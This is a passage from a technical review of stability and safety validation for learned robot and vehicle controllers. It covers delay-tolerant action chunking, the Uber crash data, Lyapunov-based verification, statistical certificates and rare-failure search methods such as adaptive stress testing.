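In the simplest arrangement, the robot finishes a chunk, stops, and waits for the next one. Black and colleagues point out that these pauses slow the robot and make its motion differ from the training data.

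In asynchronous execution, the robot continues with the old action chunk while the policy computes a new one. By the time the new chunk is ready, its first d actions are out of date, so the robot skips them. If the old chunk would take the arm over an obstacle and the new one would take it underneath, switching between them causes a violent jerk, and averaging them could send the arm into the obstacle.

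Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, fixes the first d actions of the new chunk to those the robot will execute anyway, then generates the rest to fit them. A real two-armed robot using this method could light a match with delays of more than 300 ms. It completed the same motion 20% faster than when it stopped between chunks.

But the new chunk still depends on an old image. *VLASH* (2025) partly addresses this by adding the commands already under way to the robot's last known position. *FutureRTC* (2026) goes further and predicts what the cameras will see when the new actions begin.

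Agouzoul compared four methods on 40 simulated arm tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, with SmolVLA as the policy and an artificial delay of up to 20 steps:

| Method | Success without delay | Success with 20 steps of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to each new chunk when it is ready | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Real-time chunking learned in training (delays up to 8 steps) | 60% | 25% |
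| VLASH (trained on delays up to 16 steps) | 57–61% | 56% |
| A2C2, a small network that corrects every action | 70% | 58% |

The two most robust methods give the policy newer information. A2C2 does this most directly, because its small network receives the latest image at every step and adjusts the next action. The system can therefore tolerate a delay in the large model's plan as long as the small network corrects actions quickly enough. VLASH's result is an upper bound, because the tested version received the robot's true future positions from the demonstrations, which a real robot would not have.

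How the methods rank depends on the task. In a set of fast-moving two-dimensional tasks, models trained to use real-time chunking worked well even at delays longer than those they had trained on. Real-time chunking without extra training increased the delay by adding 64 ms to each SmolVLA computation.

### Perception errors that persist

Most perception scores average over frames, but a robot's response to an error also depends on the neighbouring frames. Suppose a camera misplaces the battery by 10 mm in one frame out of ten, always in the same direction, and the gripper corrects 20% of the measured gap at each step. If the bad frames are evenly spaced, each one moves the gripper 2 mm off target, and it almost recovers before the next, so it is never more than 2.3 mm off. If ten bad frames in a hundred come in a row, the gripper ends up 8.9 mm off, even though the average camera error is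 still 1 mm.

Real errors often come in runs, because glare or an object blocking the view usually lasts for more than one frame. A knocked camera can stay misaligned for the rest of the task. Suppose it rotates every correction by an angle θ, so that the gripper moves in slightly the wrong direction. Matsunaga proves that, for a two-dimensional gap and θ up to a right angle, the limit on k becomes 2cos((dπ + θ)/(2d+1)).

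Without delay, rotating the camera by 20 degrees lowers the limit on k only slightly, from 2 to 1.88. With two steps of delay, the same rotation lowers it from 0.618 to 0.484. A gripper with k = 0.5 is therefore stable with either the delay or the rotation alone, but unstable with both.

### The 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found from the car's recorded data that its software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but kept changing its classification of her.

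| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
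| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its classification. Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the earlier positions, so it could treat a woman who had been crossing the road for several seconds as a new, stationary object.

The lost history was only part of the problem, because even when a classification lasted and the software used her earlier positions, it assumed that vehicles and bicycles follow their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design did not consider pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The final report, however, says that the software might predict such a crossing for someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian.

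The system would have scored well here on an object detection test. A classification test would have counted the wrong labels, but would not have measured how each change of label affected the path prediction.

When the planning software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking by a further second to check the hazard and give the human operator time to take over. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. Uber had introduced the pause because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, so a weakness in perception had led to a slower response to real hazards. The operator was the main safeguard, but the software did not alert her when the pause began, and she had been looking down until about a second before the crash.

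Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and removed the pause. When Uber replayed the crash data through a newer version, the software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before it. The car was then about 75 metres away and needed roughly 30 metres to stop at the hardest braking the original software allowed. The replay is good evidence of when braking would have started, but it cannot show how much of the improvement came from keeping the history, because the newer version included other changes.

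### A changed view in the middle of a task

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how 14 robot policies cope when a simulated scene changes after the arm has started to move. Each of its 8,000 cases compares an undisturbed run with a disturbed one. The disturbed run repeats the same actions until the gripper approaches its target, and then the simulator makes one lasting change, such as moving the target, shifting the camera or adding image noise. Because both runs start the same way, a policy's earlier mistakes cannot explain any difference between them.

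Success rates fell for all 14 policies, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. MolmoAct2, the best policy after the changes, fell from 80.3% to 66.9%. SmolVLA lost the fewest points only because it started at 26.1%, and it failed in 56.1% of the cases it had solved without a change. Moving the target lowered success the most for 11 of the 14 policies. Image noise reduced Fast-WAM's success rate from 43.4% to 0.3%.

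The researchers also ran three policies with the camera already in its new position at the start:

| Policy | Original view | New view from the start | View changes mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

On average, changing the view during the task did less harm than using the new view from the start. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the new view itself. Starting with a familiar view let the arm get close to the target before the view changed.

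The timing of the view change still mattered in 84 cases across the three policies, where a policy succeeded with either view from the start but failed when the view changed midway. In 13 of these cases, the arm executed no leftover actions from before the change, so slow reactions cannot explain every failure.

Replanning more often did not eliminate the drop in success after a change either. In 18 combinations of policy and replanning interval, success after a change stayed 11.1 to 23.0 percentage points below success without one. X-VLA's success after a change rose from 10.8% when it replanned every two actions to 39.2% when it replanned every 16. Zhang, Jin and colleagues changed the length of X-VLA's predicted chunks along with the interval, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fresh observations. The result is consistent with the theory of action chunking, in which frequent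 feedback can make a policy's mistakes worse.

### Switching between stable controllers

Many robots have a planning layer that chooses between several controllers. Even if each controller is stable, the choice can make the robot unstable.

Suppose a gripper has a sideways gap of p millimetres and a tilt of q degrees. It has one controller for each error:

tilt controller: p becomes 0.5p + q, and q becomes 0.5q

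gap controller: p becomes 0.5p, and q becomes 0.5q + p

The tilt controller straightens the gripper but pushes it sideways in the process, and the gap controller does the reverse. Either one eventually removes both errors if the planner leaves it running. Now let the planner choose whichever controller deals with the larger number. The table gives the gap and tilt from a start of 10 mm and 10 degrees:

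| | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt controller only | 12.5 mm, 2.5° | 5.6 mm, 0.6° | 2.0 mm, 0.2° |
| Gap controller only | 2.5 mm, 12.5° | 0.6 mm, 5.6° | 0.2 mm, 2.0° |
| Controller for the larger error | 7.5 mm, 17.5° | 10.6 mm, 25.6° | 15.5 mm, 37.3° |

Each of the planner's choices looks sensible, but each controller enlarges the other's error, and the planner switches before that added error has faded. Both errors die out if the planner keeps each controller for at least three steps, a minimum that control engineers call a dwell time. Another remedy is hysteresis, where the planner switches only when the other controller is clearly preferable, so small changes cannot make it switch back and forth.

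Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, extend this analysis to AI agents that adjust a controller's settings, switch controllers and take time to decide, all during the same run. In the version they simulate, stability requires a positive margin

λ = γ − Lρ − βτ − (ln ν)/T

Here γ is the rate at which each controller reduces an energy-like measure of error by itself. The other terms subtract the effects of adaptation at speed ρ, a delay of τ seconds and a switch every T seconds on average. L and β set how much is subtracted for a given adaptation speed and delay, and ν is the largest factor by which a switch can raise the energy. The full version also has terms for changing goals and rearranging the software.

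In one simulation, γ was 0.609. Adaptation used 0.120 of it, a delay of 0.03 seconds used 0.075, and switching every four seconds used 0.197, which left a margin of 0.217. Increasing the delay to about 0.12 seconds would use up that margin. A team responsible for only one of these terms could keep it within a reasonable limit and still help push the total above γ. Eslami and Yu draw the same conclusion for systems with several agents, where no single agent may be able to check the whole condition.

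A positive margin guarantees stability under the theorem's assumptions, but a system with a negative margin may still be stable. Eslami and Yu call the sign of λ a reliable early indicator, based on one stable run and one unstable run with a margin of −4.66. These runs are too far apart to show much about cases where the margin is near zero. Eslami and Yu also acknowledge that the constants may be hard to determine for a system that includes a large language model.

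### Language models in control of robots

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, tested language models at several levels of a robot's control system. At the lowest level, the models chose motor commands themselves. Controlling a legged robot this way in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, but the models made one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the researchers paused the simulator while the models computed.

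Even with the pauses, Claude Opus 4.6 could keep a simulated four-legged robot balanced but could not make it stand up, and no model got a humanoid to stand. Delay cannot explain these failures, because the pauses removed it. When the models instead wrote a program to control the four-legged robot, several balanced it for nearly two seconds.

At a higher level, the model sent speed and turn-rate commands to a trained walking policy. Claude Mythos Preview scored highest, with 54 out of 100 across 11 navigation tasks. The models often lost track of the robot's position. Adding the robot's compass heading to each image as text helped every model configuration, more consistently than extra visual aids did. On a real four-legged robot, every model failed to complete a loop of an office corridor. Some missed a turning, while others issued a turn, wrongly inferred that the robot had entered the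 next corridor, and ended up steering it back the way it had come.

Long plans were difficult too. In one task, the model saw a map of a corridor and had to plan every movement in advance, then execute the route open-loop, with no camera to correct mistakes. Without correction, a heading error of 5 degrees puts a robot almost 0.9 metres off course after 10 metres. Practice helped on a simple L-shaped corridor, but on a longer course neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed a trial after 20 practice runs.

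For arm tasks, the researchers also let language models supervise MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model. The supervisor could accept, change or replace each action. On 40 standard tasks, every supervised version did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it too often replaced actions that would have worked. Berman and colleagues did not measure whether these interventions made errors grow, so the results are evidence that the models worked poorly together, not that the system was unstable in the strict sense. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete by itself, supervision by the strongest models produced some successes.

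## Can stability be proved?

Unlike a test, a stability proof covers every state in a region over unlimited time. Engineers can now produce such proofs for small neural controllers if they can write exact equations for the machine. None of the proofs below covers a robot that handles objects using camera images, and researchers have to accept weaker guarantees for such robots.

### Lyapunov's method

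Consider a machine that should come to rest at x = 0 and whose state changes according to

x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + 0.1·x(t)³

Near zero the cubic term hardly matters, and the distance from the target shrinks by about 10% a step. Further out, the cubic term pushes the state away. We can find where this starts by using V = x². Each step multiplies V by (0.9 + 0.1x²)², which is less than 1 exactly when |x| is less than 1. V is therefore a Lyapunov function between −1 and 1, meaning that it is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. A run that starts in this interval cannot leave it, because leaving would require V to rise.

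A state that starts at exactly 1 never moves. One that starts at 1.01 passes 2 after 21 steps and then grows ever faster. The region of attraction is thus the interval from −1 to 1, excluding the endpoints. An engineer who tested thousands of starting states between −0.9 and 0.9 would see every run return to zero and would have no sign of the region's boundary.

Now suppose the controller has a constant bias that adds b to the state at every step. The state can rest only where 0.1·(x − x³) = b. Between 0 and 1, the left side peaks at about 0.0385, so a larger bias leaves no resting point in the interval. Two runs from x = 0 end very differently:

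| Bias | State at step 100 | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.34 | stays at 0.34 |
| 0.04 | 0.59 | passes 1 at about step 173, then grows without limit |

A per-step score would rate these two controllers almost the same. Both would probably pass a 100-step closed-loop test, since at step 100 the second run is well inside the interval and moving by less than 0.002 a step. Even the smaller bias lowers the upper edge of the region of attraction from 1 to about 0.79.

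In *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021) found a similar problem in networks trained to imitate an optimal controller. The system being controlled was unstable, had 64 state variables, and was based on a simple equation for fluid flow. They measured each network's error on 66,060 test points, then simulated the system from 100 starting states at the edge of the training range. More accurate networks were stable more often, but some very accurate ones still failed. One kept the system close to the optimal run until about time 15, after which the system became unstable.

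To fix this, they added the network's output to that of a standard linear controller and designed the sum so that the target is always a resting point. Every controller of the two new designs, including those with poor test accuracy, stabilised the system from all 100 starting states.

They also proved that if the largest command error anywhere in a region is small enough, runs that start near the target end up within a distance of it proportional to that error. The bias of 0.03 is small enough, but 0.04 is not. The theorem depends on the largest error, whereas test scores are usually averages. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues acknowledge that test data can provide only an estimate of the largest error.

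### Proving stability for a neural controller

Engineers have usually built Lyapunov functions by hand, often from a machine's physical energy, according to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025). This gets difficult quickly. One of the test systems of Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, has only two variables and is stable, yet no polynomial can serve as its Lyapunov function over the whole plane. Researchers therefore often train a second neural network to act as V:

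1. Train V, and often the controller as well, so that V falls at a sample of states.
2. Search for a counterexample, meaning a state where V does not fall.
3. Add the counterexamples to the training data and train again.
4. When the search finds nothing more, use a verifier to prove that the region contains no counterexample. If the verifier finds one, go back to step 3.

In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) ran this loop with much less computation. Earlier methods ran a slow, exact solver in every round. Yang's group searched for violations by starting from random states and repeatedly moving each one in the direction that made the violation worse, and ran the verifier only after training.

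There are infinitely many states to check, so the verifier bounds the output over whole regions. In the cubic example, the verifier might have to prove that V falls for every x between 0.1 and 0.9. Over the whole interval, V is at least 0.01 before a step and at most 0.78 after it, and these bounds are too loose to show that V falls. But for x between 0.50 and 0.51, V is at least 0.25 before the step and at most 0.223 after it, so V falls at every state in that piece. The interval can be covered by about 30 pieces on which the bounds prove that V falls.

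Close to zero, V barely changes, so the pieces would have to become ever narrower. Verifiers usually avoid this by leaving out a small zone around the target. Each extra state variable also adds much more computation. At 30 pieces per variable, a machine with two variables needs 900 boxes, and one with six needs 729 million.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) points out that plain intervals like these often give useless bounds on large regions. Better verifiers need far fewer boxes. One of them, α,β-CROWN, which Yang's group used, passes linear upper and lower bounds through the network and splits only the boxes where these bounds are too loose.

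A run can leave the region under study while V is still falling, so a falling V alone does not prove stability. Earlier methods usually dealt with this by certifying only the largest set of the form "V below some value" that fits entirely inside the region. Yang and colleagues used a larger set that extends past the region's boundary, certified the part inside, and had the verifier check that no run crosses the boundary. In their simplest example, a two-dimensional state shrinks by 10% a step inside a square. The new condition certifies the whole square, while earlier methods could certify only the circle inside it, which covers 79% of its area.

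### System sizes and run times

Yang and colleagues verified controllers for a pendulum and for a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that moves in a vertical plane. They also verified a controller for a version of the quadrotor that has to estimate its state from six lidar distance readings. That proof assumes the sensor has no noise, so the only uncertainty is where the drone starts.

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) covers machines that move in continuous time. For these machines, the verifier has to bound the product of V's slope and the machine's velocity, which is harder. In *Hyperlyve*, V is a network that is exactly linear within each of many small regions, so the verifier can treat each region separately.

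| Work | System | State variables | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor, state known | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8, including estimation errors | 8.9 hours |
| Li, Zhong and colleagues | Pole balancing on a cart | 4 | 21 hours |
| Li, Zhong and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | 58 hours |
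| Yarbrough and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | 11 seconds |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Two-joint arm | 4 | 53 minutes |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Epidemic model, no neural controller | 10 | 77 seconds |

The times are not directly comparable because those from *Hyperlyve* include the search for V, while the others cover only the final verification. The 58-hour proof is also weaker than the rest, since it establishes only that runs stay within a certain set of states, not that they converge. As the epidemic model shows, a system with more variables but simple dynamics can be easier to verify than a small arm with a neural controller. Even so, Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a V of this kind is co-NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

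The two-joint arm is the closest of these systems to a manipulation robot. Its controller, a network with four layers of 64 neurons, holds the arm still against gravity. The proof covers joint angles within 22.5 degrees of the target, and *Hyperlyve* checks that V is positive and falling throughout this range. A run that starts near the edge of the range could still leave it, so the region of attraction may be somewhat smaller.

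For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, Li, Zhong and colleagues could not complete a proof. They simulated more than a million runs from the region they had estimated, and all of them converged, but a longer search could often still find states where V did not fall. These states don't show that the drone would crash, since the fault may lie in V rather than the controller, but they leave the simulations as the only evidence of stability.

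Policies trained by reinforcement learning raise another difficulty, because a good run may involve moving away from the target first. A pendulum with a weak motor, for example, has to swing back and forth before it can get upright. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, require only that a weighted average of V over the next few steps be lower than its current value. Suppose V goes from 1 to 1.2 and then to 0.5. With the weights 0.4 and 1.6 that they used for one pendulum, the average is (0.4 × 1.2 + 1.6 × 0.5)/2 = 0.64, which is below 1, so the condition holds.

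They built V by taking the policy's own estimate of future reward and training a network to correct it. For policies that were already trained, the condition held at all 10,000 states sampled for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 sampled for the cart and pole, but this does not prove that it holds at every state. They did obtain formal proofs for controllers trained together with V, on systems with up to six state variables. For the pendulum, averaging over three steps instead of one roughly doubled the size of the certified region, but verification took longer.

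Published proofs also differ in how strict they are. Some tools leave out a sizeable zone around the target, replace functions such as sine with approximations, or accept a small numerical tolerance. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) rechecked 19 results from earlier tools under exact conditions. Only 11 passed, four failed, and the solver could not decide the other four. In the paper's own method, a language model proposes the function, and automatic solvers or the proof checker Lean verify it. The method succeeded on 81 of 105 systems, most of which have fewer than five state variables.

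### Contraction, barriers and reachable sets

Three related methods prove different things.

A contraction metric is a way of measuring distance under which any two nearby runs get closer at every step. Finding one proves incremental stability, a stronger property than convergence. In the cubic example, runs from 0.80 and 0.81 both end at zero, but the gap between them first grows from 0.010 to 0.011. Under ordinary distance, gaps shrink only where |x| is below about 0.58. A metric that gives gaps more weight when the runs are farther from zero can extend this range.

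A barrier function proves that a system starting in a permitted state never reaches an unsafe one. The function is positive or zero at every permitted starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and it increases as the system runs wherever it equals zero, so it cannot become negative during a run. In an example by Cao and colleagues, runs start within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc centred on the point (2, 2). The function 1 − x₁² − x₂² is zero on a circle of radius 1, where the controller always pushes the state inwards. This does not prove that the system reaches its target, since the state could move around inside the circle forever.

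Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after a given number of steps. It proves that the system avoids a hazard, or reaches a goal, within that time. Suppose the cubic machine starts at 0 with a bias that can vary between 0 and 0.04. After 100 steps, the reachable set runs from 0 to 0.59, which proves that the machine is safe until then. The analysis would have to run for about 73 more steps to reveal the escape. For complicated systems, the computed set is usually larger than the true one, and the excess can build up until the set includes unsafe states that the system would never enter.

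### Cameras, contact and unknown dynamics

All these proofs need an equation for what the sensors measure. A lidar reading is easy to describe, because the distance to flat ground along a ray follows from the drone's height and tilt. No comparable formula gives the pixels of a camera image, which also depend on lighting, reflections, dirt on the lens and the texture of every object in view. Yang and colleagues leave images to future work. A typical vision-language-action model is also far larger, with billions of parameters compared with a few thousand weights per layer in the arm controller above.

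Contact makes stability harder to prove because the methods require small changes in the state to have small, predictable effects. *Hyperlyve* requires the dynamics to be smooth, and Yang's method requires them to be continuous. Contact between a gripper and a battery can violate both conditions. A verifier could treat each combination of contacts as a separate system, but ten possible contact points, each either touching or not, already produce 1,024 combinations, and the verifier must also cover every switch between them.

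Unknown dynamics are a more basic problem, because a proof applies to the equations and not to the machine. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) replaces the dynamics with a second neural network and verifies that model exactly, but does not establish how closely the network matches the real robot. A small mismatch can shrink the region of attraction. In the cubic example, the region ends at 0.71 instead of 1 if the true coefficient is 0.95 instead of 0.9. Engineers can allow for this by proving stability for every coefficient in a range, but they have to know the range, and the certified region is smaller.

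### Perception error bounds

A proof can avoid the camera problem by leaving out images and assuming only a limit on the perception error. Suppose that without control, the cubic machine's next state is 1.2x + 0.1x³, and the controller subtracts 0.3 times the position estimated from the camera. A camera error of e then shifts the next state by 0.3e. If the error never exceeds 0.1, the shift never exceeds 0.03, and a run from zero stays within 0.34 of the target, however the error varies from frame to frame. If errors can reach 0.13, the shift can reach 0.039, and a lasting error of that size drives the machine out of the interval.

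The guarantee holds only while the error stays within the assumed limit, and that limit has to come from test images. Suppose an engineer measures the error on N independent images and uses the largest value as the limit. With confidence 1 − β, the share of new images whose error exceeds this limit is at most 1 − β^(1/N). For 3,000 images and 95% confidence, that is 0.1%. At 30 frames a second, the error could still exceed the limit about once every 33 seconds.

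A single bad frame would do little harm in this example, but many in a row could. The calculation also assumes that the new images were taken under the same conditions as the test images. Consecutive video frames are so similar that 3,000 of them may amount to only a few dozen independent tests.

### Statistical certificates for starting states

The same formula applies to complete runs. If 3,000 runs from randomly chosen starting states all succeed, then with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of starting states, weighted by how often they occur, lead to failure. This method needs no equations for the system, so it works for camera-based policies and for tasks that involve contact.

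*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses statistics to check sets of safe starting states that engineers have calculated from a simplified model. In one test, a car must brake to avoid hitting the car ahead. The calculation assumes that the car can brake at 8 m/s², but in the simulator it brakes at only 3 m/s². At 20 m/s, this raises the stopping distance from 25 to 67 metres, so some of the supposedly safe states end in a collision.

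Their method uses importance sampling, which draws more samples from the risky part of the set and corrects for this in the calculation. On the braking problem, the gap between the bound and the true failure rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for ordinary sampling.

The certificate is valid only if the engineer knows how often each starting state occurs in use, the samples are independent, a reliable check decides whether each run failed, and the simulator behaves like the real machine. Each run in the braking test lasts 10 seconds, so the certificate does not cover later failures.

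The certificate does not rule out bad starting states either. Suppose an engineer wrongly believes that the cubic machine is safe from −1.0005 to 1.0005. About one in 2,000 starting states in this range leads to failure, so there is a 22% chance that 3,000 runs from random starting states will include no failures.

Statistical methods scale much better to large systems. *SCORE* (2026) describes a statistical check of a region of attraction that handled 500 state variables within ten minutes, while a method combining neural networks with an exact solver handled at most two variables. But the 500-variable system was linear, and engineers can determine the stability of a linear system directly from its eigenvalues. The result shows that the calculation scales, but does not show how well it would work on a robot.

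Some certificates instead include randomness in the equations. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains controllers together with a proof that the system reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states with at least 95% probability. In one example, a pendulum under random disturbances must swing upright without spinning too fast. The proof holds for every permitted starting state, but it requires an exact description of the random disturbances. A 95% guarantee is also modest for a robot that must repeat its task many times.

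### The case for probabilistic guarantees

He, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* that researchers should make probabilistic guarantees their main goal for complex robots and cars. The number of situations to check grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the surroundings, and methods that cover all of them tend to be too slow or too cautious. They know of no proof that any self-driving car will never crash on real roads. They propose proving that the failure rate is below a chosen threshold, and lowering the threshold as the system improves. For large-scale use, they cite example thresholds of one failure per 10,000 items for manipulation robots and one per billion flight hours for aircraft.

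This is a reasonable goal, and for a policy with billions of parameters there is currently almost no alternative. But it replaces assumptions about equations with assumptions about how often each situation occurs. He and colleagues warn that differences between a simulator and the real world can make a system look safer than it is. How often some situations occur also depends on the robot, since people behave differently around a machine that hesitates. For these situations, He and colleagues suggest assuming the worst plausible behaviour, which brings back some of the caution they want to avoid.

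A failure rate is also an average over all situations, so a picking robot could meet the threshold of one in 10,000 and still drop every glass bottle it handles, if bottles are rare enough. If the warehouse later stocks more bottles, the certificate no longer applies, even though nobody has changed the robot.

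## How can rare catastrophic failures be found?

The simplest way to look for failures is to simulate many runs under random conditions. But if a robot fails once in a million runs, 2,000 runs have only a 0.2% chance of including a failure. Finding one takes a million runs on average, and measuring the failure rate to within about 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100 million runs. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting et al., 2024) used random simulation on a lunar lander that misses its landing pad about once in 1.8 million attempts. The 2 billion runs would take one processor core 520 days.

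Faster methods search for dangerous conditions. They represent everything random about a run as one long list of numbers, x, called the disturbance. It might contain the sensor error at every step, gusts of wind and the movements of other cars. A disturbance model, p(x), describes how likely each list is. If nothing else in the simulator is random, x determines the whole run, including whether it ends in failure.

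If P is the overall probability of failure, the distribution of failures, p(x given failure), equals p(x)/P for every x that leads to failure and zero for every other x. Sampling from it would give the same mix of failures as running random simulations for years and discarding the successes.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure, P. A method can be good at one and useless for another. For example, a search that produces 500 collisions proves that the car can crash, but that count doesn't measure how often it will.

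### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates P with far fewer runs. The tester draws the runs from a different distribution, q(x), in which dangerous conditions are more common, and weights each failed run by p(x)/q(x) to correct for this. The estimate of P is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose one item in 1,000 is a glass bottle, and the robot drops 5% of bottles and nothing else. The true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, so 1,000 random runs would include about one bottle and probably no drops. If the tester makes half of the items bottles, 1,000 runs include about 500 bottles and 25 drops. To correct for the extra bottles, the tester weights each drop by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate is then 25 × 0.002/1,000, which matches the true rate of 1 in 20,000. Random simulation would need about 500,000 runs to produce 25 drops.

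The method depends on a good choice of q. Suppose the robot also dropped one ordinary item during these runs. That drop would have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, and would add 40 times as much to the estimate as all 25 bottles together. If the tester had simulated only bottles, the estimate would leave out drops of other items, and the tester could not detect the omission from the result. The ideal q is the distribution of failures, but calculating it requires already knowing P.

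In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict which bumps in the ground would make a simulated four-legged robot fail, then tested the robot on those bumps more often. They estimated a failure rate of 0.0358% from about 120,000 runs. At that rate, the same number of runs on random bumps would have produced about 43 failures, but theirs produced at least 681.

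They also used the method on a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate. From 50 trials, they estimated a failure rate of 11%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 17%. The weights were very uneven, so the effective sample size, calculated with a standard formula, was only 12.4.

### Falsification and safety scores

Falsification is the search for any disturbance that makes the system break a stated rule. Recording only whether a run ended in a collision does little to guide the search, because nearly every run ends without one. Testers therefore use a robustness score, which measures how far a run stayed from failure. For collisions between two vehicles, this is usually the minimum distance between them during the run.

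The previous section's machine with a cubic term shows why this helps. It passes a 100-step test with a constant bias of either 0.03 or 0.04, but it stays at least 0.66 from the edge of the safe interval with the smaller bias and comes within 0.41 with the larger. An optimiser would therefore try larger biases next.

Rules with several conditions need a combined score. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Each margin is the actual separation minus its limit. The score at each moment is the larger of the two margins, and the score of the run is the lowest of these values. A score below zero means the aircraft broke the rule. If the aircraft are 450 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet apart vertically at the worst moment, the margins are −50 and 30, so the run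 scores 30 and the rule holds.

An optimiser can then try a batch of disturbances, rank them by score and draw the next batch near the worst ones. The tester can replay any failure the optimiser finds. The system may still be unsafe if the search finds no failures, because falsification usually covers only a limited part of the failure space, as Dietrich and colleagues point out.

The same score can help estimate P. In multilevel splitting, the tester first measures how often two cars come within, say, 20 metres of each other. The tester then copies those runs with small random changes and measures how often the cars come within 10 metres, and so on down to a collision. If each of six stages has a 10% probability, P is one in a million. With 1,000 independent samples per stage, the estimate would typically be off by about 23%, and random simulation would need more than 18 million runs to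 match that. In practice the copies resemble each other, so the advantage is smaller.

Companies already use such techniques. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system tests, practitioners said that a key limitation is the large number of variables in a scenario.

### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification can produce failures that no planner could prevent. For example, almost any car will crash if an oncoming driver swerves into its lane at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method and applies it to an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

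The method uses reinforcement learning to train a second agent, which controls the disturbances that the car or aircraft faces. At every step, this agent chooses a disturbance, such as an error in the measured position of another vehicle. It receives a bonus if the run ends in a failure, or a penalty that grows with the miss distance if it does not. At each earlier step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failure earns the highest reward.

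This reward favours small, persistent errors. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step, and a failure requires a total error of three standard deviations. Putting the whole error into one step lowers the agent's reward by 4.5 points compared with no noise, but spreading it evenly over nine steps lowers it by only 0.5. The lunar lander failures that Delecki and colleagues found fit this pattern. Their analysis suggested that constant offsets in the lander's measured position and tilt made it drift off the pad.

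Lee and colleagues also describe a version that runs two systems side by side and rewards failures that occur in only one of them. Developers can use it to check whether an update has introduced a new weakness.

The main drawback is that once the agent has learned one reliable way to cause a crash, it tends to repeat it because it gains little by looking for others. The reward can also discourage it from finding any failure. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, explain that without a guide such as distance, the agent may learn to choose only likely disturbances, which are usually harmless. They used a different exploration algorithm, Go-Explore, to find collisions with a crossing pedestrian that other reinforcement-learning methods missed.

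### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Delecki and colleagues tried to recover the whole distribution of failures. Their method trains a diffusion model, the type of network that many image generators use, to produce disturbances:

1. Draw disturbances from p(x), simulate the runs, calculate their robustness scores and train the diffusion model on all of them.
2. Set a cut-off so that the least safe 30% or 50% of these runs score below it.
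3. Ask the model for disturbances with scores between the current cut-off and failure, and simulate those.
4. Retrain the model on every sample so far that scores below the cut-off, move the cut-off down to the least safe 30% or 50% of the new runs, and repeat from step 3 until the cut-off reaches failure.

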